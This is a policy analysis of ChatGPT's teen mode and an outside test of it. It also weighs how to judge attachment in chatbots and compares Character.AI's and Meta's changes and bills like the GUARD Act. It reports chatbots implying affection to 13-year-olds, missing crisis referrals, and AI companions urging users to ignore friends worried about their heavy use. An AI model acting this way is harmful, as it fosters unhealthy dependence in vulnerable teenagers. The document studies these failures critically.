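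The institute relies on developmental reasoning for that. Its own account of the test, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), quotes Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician on its board of advisors. She says that feeling understood is especially rewarding at this age, and that talking to a bot that always agrees involves less friction than talking to friends or family. Mitch Prinstein, an outside psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that humanlike language in AI isn't good for children and probably isn't for adults either. Both opinions are informed, but neither is based on the replies the institute collected.

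### Weaknesses of the test

The institute acknowledges that its two periods came one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could look like an effect of the teen version. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, nine days into the second period, and some of the later replies may have come from it. After the launch, replies to mental health prompts also became about half as long, and their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. No one would deliberately make replies harder for 13-year-olds to read, so this looks like a side effect of something else.

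Because of this uncertainty, the test can't show whether the teen version caused the fall in hotline referrals. But if ChatGPT tells a 13-year-old that it likes their chats, that breaks OpenAI's promise regardless of which model produced the sentence or what ChatGPT would have written in July.

The comparison measures only the effect of the August changes, because the July accounts also belonged to teenagers and OpenAI had been applying its December 2025 principles and content limits to such accounts for months. Similar replies before and after suggest that the August changes did little, but they don't show that the teen rules as a whole have no effect. To test that, the researchers would have had to put the same 168 prompts to adult accounts.

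The institute published percentages for the crisis prompts but not for the relationship prompts, where it described most replies as unchanged, listed the most common faults and quoted examples. Readers therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT implied feelings in 30% of replies or 80%, and couldn't detect a modest improvement in a later test. The institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Agreement matters much more for a phrase like "I'm glad you told me", which raters might judge differently, than for a refusal of sexual roleplay, which anyone can recognise.

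ChatGPT's memory could also have affected the results. The testers left it on, as most teenagers would, and at least some accounts received hundreds of prompts. ChatGPT may have adjusted its tone to a user who kept asking about its hobbies and fears. A real teenager's account also builds up a history, but that history doesn't usually consist of test questions.

The institute did not test voice conversations or the settings for style and tone, although it had questioned the warmth settings at the launch. Both omissions probably make ChatGPT look less like a companion than it can be.

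The testers were researchers posing as teenagers. This was the right choice for crisis prompts, since it would be wrong to ask a distressed child to send them. But it limits what the tests can show about ordinary conversation, because real teenagers change the subject, make private jokes and come back the next day.

### Funding and OpenAI's reply

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which gave the product the worst possible rating, receives money from OpenAI and from other technology companies whose products it reviews. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. Fear of losing the money would have encouraged a kinder rating, so it can't explain the harsh one. But Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's safety, and alarming results attract more attention than reassuring ones. The quoted replies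 are useful even to readers who suspect the institute of bias, because anyone with a teen account can try similar messages.

The institute sent OpenAI a draft before publication and made some factual corrections. OpenAI told the institute that parent and teen accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this to a help page. Some of the institute's accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and none of the new accounts produced an alert.

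OpenAI has said that the testing does not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Fried, ABC News and NPR report that it objects to the findings on parental alerts, the time that age prediction needs and crisis referrals. On referrals, OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show that users under 18 saw hotline information more often during the test period. None of the reported objections deals with the replies about friendship, feelings or crushes, so the institute's evidence on attachment remains largely unchallenged, though OpenAI may simply have answered the charges that made headlines.

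### OpenAI's own tests

At the launch, OpenAI promised to include evaluations for users under 18 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It named self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content as subjects, but not emotional attachment.

OpenAI filled this gap 16 days later with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes emotional reliance as one of six categories in its teen evaluations. Astra scored better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with the teen protections on. It also says it built the teen rules into Astra's later training, which should make the model more consistent than one that depends mainly on instructions added to each conversation.

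OpenAI introduced the emotional reliance score before the teen version, in its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, to test ChatGPT for users in general. The company gives a model difficult conversations, and a second language model checks each reply for content that violates OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The score is the share of replies without such content. It rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 0.976 for the October version. In November 2025, the test became a standard part of OpenAI's safety review before a release, according to the *GPT-5.1 System Card*.

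Voice models have scored lower. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports that the two new voice models scored 0.91 and 0.89 for emotional reliance, while both earlier voice modes scored 0.72. The prompts were artificial, deliberately hard and different from those in the text tests, so the scores don't prove that ChatGPT handles emotional reliance worse when it speaks. But about one in ten of the new models' replies to these hard prompts still failed, and the institute left voice out of its tests.

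OpenAI and the institute probably counted different things as failures, which would explain why OpenAI reported near-perfect scores in 2025 and further progress in 2026 while the institute found friendly, emotional replies throughout its test. OpenAI's 2025 guidance targeted exclusive attachment that damages someone's life, so ChatGPT saying that its favourite colour is blue would not count as a failure. The teen evaluation uses stricter standards, but a reply could still pass a test for emotional reliance and break the separate rule on implied feelings.

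The tests also use different kinds of conversation. OpenAI deliberately picks hard cases, many of them from real use, and warns that the results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary conversation. The institute mostly used prompts that a bored or curious 13-year-old might type. A company that concentrates on hard cases could fix those without changing how its chatbot handles small talk.

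Using a language model as the grader lets OpenAI score thousands of replies by the same standard. But a grader that has learned to write "I'm glad you told me" may not flag that phrase as a violation. OpenAI could ease this concern by publishing a sample of replies that passed and failed, with the grader's reasons. It could also run the institute's 168 prompts through its own test to show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and how much from the scoring.

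### A procedure for judging such a product

A school, regulator or parents' group could run a better test of attachment than either of these. It would not require special access, but it would take several weeks.

1. Write down the exact rules before collecting any replies, including the date of the edition. Decide in advance how to mark borderline phrases such as "I'm glad" and "I understand".

2. Choose messages of several kinds. Some should be small talk about the chatbot's likes and its day, some should use affectionate words in passing, and some should ask outright whether it has feelings. Include romance that is open and romance that is only implied. Add goodbyes, worries about overuse and plain homework questions. Write some in pairs that differ only in whether the teenager is attached to a person or to the chatbot, to see whether it suggests outside help equally often.

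3. Send each message from a teen account and an adult account on the same day. Both will then normally be using the same version of the model, so any consistent difference is probably the work of the teen rules. This also avoids having to guess what changed between July and September.

4. Vary the length of the conversations. Put the same message at the start of a new chat, after 20 messages and after 100, and again on an account that has chatted every day for two weeks with memory on. Small failure rates add up over a long chat. If each reply had a 1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, a teenager would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one failure in 100 replies. Record when each reminder appears, in both minutes and messages, and repeat one long session with the same messages split across several chats.

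5. Repeat every message at least ten times, using fresh accounts where possible, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a reply goes wrong one time in five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time, while ten runs will miss it only 11% of the time. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even 30 good replies in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

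6. Have at least two people score every reply without knowing which account it came from or when. They should mark each rule separately and also mark replies that are cold, preachy or humiliating, or the best score will go to a chatbot that no teenager would use. Ask some teenagers to judge the tone as well.

7. Publish the failure rate for each rule and how far the scorers agreed beyond chance. If two scorers each fail 80% of replies at random, they will still agree 68% of the time. Agreement on 84% of replies would then be only halfway from chance to perfect, which would suggest that the rule needs clearer wording before anyone blames the model for breaking it.

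8. Run a shorter version of the test whenever the company changes the model or the rules.

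## Choosing between limits on manner and removing companion chat for minors

When ChatGPT fails a test of how it talks to teenagers, OpenAI can keep correcting its manner or stop offering them companion chat. Character.AI and Meta have already taken chatbot characters away from under-18s. Some campaigners and lawmakers would go further and bar minors from companion chatbots, or even from ChatGPT. The choice depends heavily on what teenagers do when a company turns them away, and there is very little evidence about that.

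### The case for changing how ChatGPT talks

OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) argues that teenagers will need AI at school and work, so governments should help them use it well instead of keeping them away from it. OpenAI wants the law to make companies directly reduce specific dangers, such as emotional dependence.

A more practical argument is that ChatGPT has no companionship feature to remove. A teenager can use the same text box to ask about chemistry and complain about her sister. To end companionship use, OpenAI would have to confine teenagers to something like study mode or use a classifier to cut off personal conversations. The classifier might also cut off a boy who wants help wording an apology to a friend.

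But limits on manner have to hold in every reply, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 results show that ChatGPT often broke them. Character.AI had similar trouble before it stopped offering chat to teens. According to Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, testers easily got sexual content from companion chatbots, even on Character.AI with its teen protections on.

In May 2026, OpenAI also recommended to European regulators that chatbots avoid "initiating, reinforcing, or escalating" humanlike behaviour that may lead children to see them as friends. In August, it reportedly gave ChatGPT a less strict rule that warns only against initiating relational framing.

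### Character.AI ends open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company called the move "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

The change took effect on November 25. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one replacement, Stories, as visual tales in which the user steers the plot. Teenagers can still spend an evening with a favourite character this way, but choosing what happens next gives them little chance to confide in it.

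The best argument for removing companion chat for minors is that anyone can check whether it is gone. A tester with a teen account only has to look for the chat box, while checking limits on manner requires judging whether a reply such as "I'm glad you told me" implies a feeling. Removal also stays equally effective over time, whereas a model's manner can slip during a long conversation.

Removing companion chat for minors still depends on knowing who is under 18, because a 15-year-old who passes as an adult keeps full access to it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's age checks the day after it announced the limit.

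There is little public evidence of where Character.AI's teenagers went. Some may have stayed for Stories, and others may have registered again as adults, joined another companion app, started confiding in ChatGPT or stopped using chatbots for company. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the company holds data from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. That figure gives only a rough idea of how many teenagers lost a companion, because many of the accounts may have been dormant and minors who gave a false age may not be counted.

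### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that a chatbot company needs teenage users to survive, though losing them probably didn't help. OpenAI would also risk less than Character.AI did by removing companion chat, since most people use ChatGPT for other things.

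The sale created a new danger for teenagers who had confided in the characters, because their chats were among the company's assets. Forty-two attorneys general objected. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI with a bid of more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. The buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data, but it will receive adults' chat histories, which may include those of teenagers who passed as adults. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. The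 buyer has promised to maintain safety standards, but the announcement doesn't say whether under-18s will remain barred from open-ended chat.

### Meta removes the characters but keeps the assistant

Meta, which owns Instagram and Messenger, offers a general assistant called Meta AI and chatbots called AI characters, which have invented personalities. In October 2025 it planned to let families decide whether teenagers could chat with the characters. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters.

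Three months later, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters altogether, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*. Adults kept their access. The pause was still in place in mid-2026, when Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* stated that teenagers could chat only with Meta AI. Meta added parental controls to its separate Meta AI app in October, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, doesn't mention the characters returning.

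Meta could remove the characters without taking away homework help because they were a separate feature. But teenagers can still confide in the assistant. Most of the British adults who used AI for company used general-purpose assistants for it. Meta therefore still needs rules on how its assistant talks.

Meta's parental controls are a weak substitute for such rules. Parents can see the topics their teenager raised over the past seven days but not the messages. A father who saw the topic "relationships" couldn't tell whether his daughter had asked for advice about a boyfriend or was treating Meta AI as a romantic partner.

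### Keeping minors out

Some companies admit only adults. Anthropic, for example, has long limited its Claude chatbot to people aged 18 and over. Common Sense Media wants no one under 18 to use companion chatbots. After the October 2026 test results, it also called for teenagers to stay off ChatGPT until it is shown to be safe.

The best argument for removing companion chat for minors is precaution. Any damage to teenagers' social development could be hard to undo, whereas a company can lift an age limit at any time. Younger teenagers may need the most protection. Common Sense Media found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than 15- to 17-year-olds to trust an AI companion's advice. It also reports that when testers said their friends were worried about their heavy use, AI companions discouraged them from listening to those friends.

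The organisation's own survey found that 80% of teenagers who had used companions still spent more time with real friends than with the companions. This suggests that a complete ban would cover many teenagers whose friendships are not in obvious danger, though it doesn't rule out serious harm to the others.

"Until it is shown to be safe" also needs a definition. The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating because of how it handled crises, so OpenAI could fix those failures and the chatbot could still tell a 13-year-old it likes their chats. A safety standard would need separate measures of attachment. Researchers would also need some teenagers to keep using the product in supervised trials, because trials on adults would not settle whether companion chat is safe for teenagers.

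An adults-only rule can also reduce protection for teenagers who evade it. A company that officially has no young users has little reason to write rules for them. A 14-year-old who enters a false birthday may get a chatbot designed only for adults.

### Where the bills stand

The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors across the United States. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and not professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves.

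The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. A Republican and a Democratic representative introduced a House version the same day, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Neither chamber appears to have passed it since. In November, senators were trying to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill, but *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes measures on sexual exploitation and doesn't mention the GUARD Act. If Congress doesn't pass the GUARD Act before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

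Other senators prefer to regulate what chatbots do. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a July proposal that would forbid romantic interactions with children and require safeguards for parents, which is close to OpenAI's approach. A June bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Supporters of federal action disagree about how strict it should be. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four online safety proposals in August, some covering chatbots, after several senators had called a package passed by the House "toothless".

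In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, arguing that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. His concern was reasonable, because no test can prove that a language model will never produce a harmful reply, and a cautious company might have shut minors out.

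In September 2026 Newsom instead signed Adam's Law, which lets children use companion chatbots. California has therefore moved towards limits on manner and time, though it has made them compulsory.

Any ban on companions has to define them. A narrow definition that leaves out general-purpose assistants could miss most companionship use, while a broad one could stop a 16-year-old from using ChatGPT for algebra. Civil liberties and privacy groups have already criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products. OpenAI has asked European regulators to keep a clear legal distinction between AI tools and other digital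 services.

### If lonely teenagers move to less careful apps

OpenAI argues that teenagers who can't use a safe chatbot will find a less safe one. Representative Blake Moore, who leads the GUARD Act in the House, expects that a ban will lead minors to spend more time with people. Neither has offered figures to support these predictions.

Which option does less harm can depend on how many teenagers would move to another app, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 teenagers use ChatGPT for company, and ordinary ChatGPT does each of them one unit of harm on average. A careless companion app would do each of them three units, and those who stopped altogether would suffer none. If limits on manner cut ChatGPT's harm by a fifth but drive five teenagers to the app, the total is 91 units (95 × 0.8, plus 5 × 3). Shutting all 100 out of ChatGPT would do less harm than that only if no more than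 30 of them moved to the app and the rest stopped.

The result depends on the assumptions. If ChatGPT doesn't follow its own rules, the limits achieve less and a ban looks better. If the alternative app is much worse than ChatGPT, a ban can be harmful even if only a few teenagers switch. A law that covers every app would leave teenagers with fewer alternatives than one company's decision to exclude them, provided that foreign and obscure apps comply.

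This objection applies much less to Character.AI. A teenager who left it for ChatGPT would have moved from a product built for companionship to one with rules against it. Closing a companion app could therefore reduce harm even if nobody stopped talking to chatbots. Researchers could examine this by surveying former users or checking whether downloads of rival companion apps rose in late November 2025, though downloads alone wouldn't show how old the new users were or whether they became attached.

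Limits on manner can also push teenagers toward other chatbots, since a 14-year-old who has just heard that ChatGPT can't like her back may look for one that says it does.

### Help that some teenagers get nowhere else

A ban may most hurt teenagers who have nobody else to talk to. *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, from the online safety non-profit ConnectSafely, cites a survey in which teenagers with fewer social connections were the most likely to turn to chatbots for company. ConnectSafely warns against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is, and argues against one rule for everyone. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, similarly opposes blanket bans because they cut children off from useful tools, and favours transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls.

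Supporters of a ban can reply that isolated teenagers may also be in the most danger. A chatbot that comforts a boy every night may be the reason he never tells his aunt what is wrong. There is also little evidence of lasting benefit, since the relief seen in brief experiments has mostly not appeared in longer ones. Parental controls require an attentive parent, so they are a poor safeguard for a teenager with nobody to turn to.

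The possible loss to teenagers who are cut off still affects the calculation. In the earlier example, if being cut off did an average of half a unit of harm to each teenager who stopped using chatbots, a ban would do less harm only if no more than 16 of the 100 moved to the careless app.

A teenager without Meta's characters can still ask an assistant how to start a conversation or whether a friend's behaviour is normal. She would lose that help if she had no chatbot at all, so the objection about lost help is much stronger against an adults-only ChatGPT than against removing characters.

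A company that removes companion chat must also decide how much notice to give. Character.AI gave teenagers less than four weeks. People have grieved when an update changed a companion's personality, so losing the companion entirely could be painful. A longer wind-down would give teenagers time to save stories they had written and find someone else to confide in. It would also keep them on the product longer, so it makes little sense where the chatbot is encouraging self-harm.

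### Whether adults should have the same limits

Elgan argued on the day of the launch that if these restrictions protect teenagers, OpenAI should apply them to adults too. He points out that by October 2025 the company had defined unhealthy attachment and estimated how common it was, yet ten months later it tightened the settings only for teenagers. He thinks adults would lose nothing useful, because ChatGPT would be just as informative. In his view, OpenAI leaves adults unprotected because attached users pay for subscriptions, see more advertising and don't switch to rivals.

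In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a cooler manner reduced attachment without making the chatbot less helpful, which supports part of this argument. The evidence that a chatbot's manner matters is stronger for adults than for the teenagers OpenAI chose to protect.

But the warmer versions did adults no measurable harm on average, and the cooler ones left people feeling less understood. With a cooler chatbot, some adults would therefore lose something they value, and the average adult might gain little. There is more reason for caution with teenagers, whom the trial did not include.

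OpenAI's principle is to treat adults as adults. In its September 2025 statement on teenagers' safety, it said that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should flirt with adults who ask it to. Elgan is right that attachment can be profitable, but that doesn't prove OpenAI's belief in adult freedom is insincere.

OpenAI could respect that freedom and still make the teen rules on feelings and friendship the default for everyone, with an affectionate version for adults who ask. A universal default would also protect teenagers whom age prediction mistakes for adults. Those teenagers could still ask for the affectionate version unless OpenAI reserved it for people who had proved their age, which would require more adults to hand over a selfie or an identity document. Even without that check, the default would help those who never thought to change it.

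### The options compared

The table lists what each approach needs in order to work. The last row is the universal default, which OpenAI has not adopted.

| Option | Who is covered | What a teenager loses | What must work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on manner (ChatGPT for Teens) | Accounts OpenAI identifies as under 18 | Romance, endearments and apparent affection | The model follows the rules in every conversation, and age prediction finds teenagers | A cooler manner reduced attachment in adults, but ChatGPT often broke its rules in the October test |
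| No characters, but an assistant (Meta) | Accounts Meta identifies as teenagers' | Chats with invented personalities | The assistant doesn't become the new companion | No direct evidence on attachment; most British adults seeking company from AI used general assistants |
| No open-ended chat (Character.AI) | Users the company identifies as under 18 | Free conversation with any character | Age checks hold, and few teenagers move to worse apps | Easy to verify, but little is known about where users went |
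| No teenagers on ChatGPT until it is shown to be safe (Common Sense Media) | Everyone under 18 | Homework help as well as company | Age checks stop false birthdays, and someone defines "safe" | Serious failures in crisis tests; no trial of removing access |
| National ban on companions (GUARD Act) | Minors in the United States | Companion apps, and perhaps general assistants | A workable definition, age checks and enforcement against small apps | None from practice, since the bill is not law |
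| Compulsory limits on manner and time (Adam's Law) | Children using companion chatbots in California | Claims of emotion, and long sessions unless a parent allows them | Companies track time across chats, and models follow the rules | None yet, since most duties begin in July 2027 |
| Teen rules on feelings and friendship as everyone's default | All users, with a choice for adults | The same apparent affection as under the teen rules | The model follows the rules, and teenagers don't simply switch them off | Less attachment in adults, with no average gain in emotional health |
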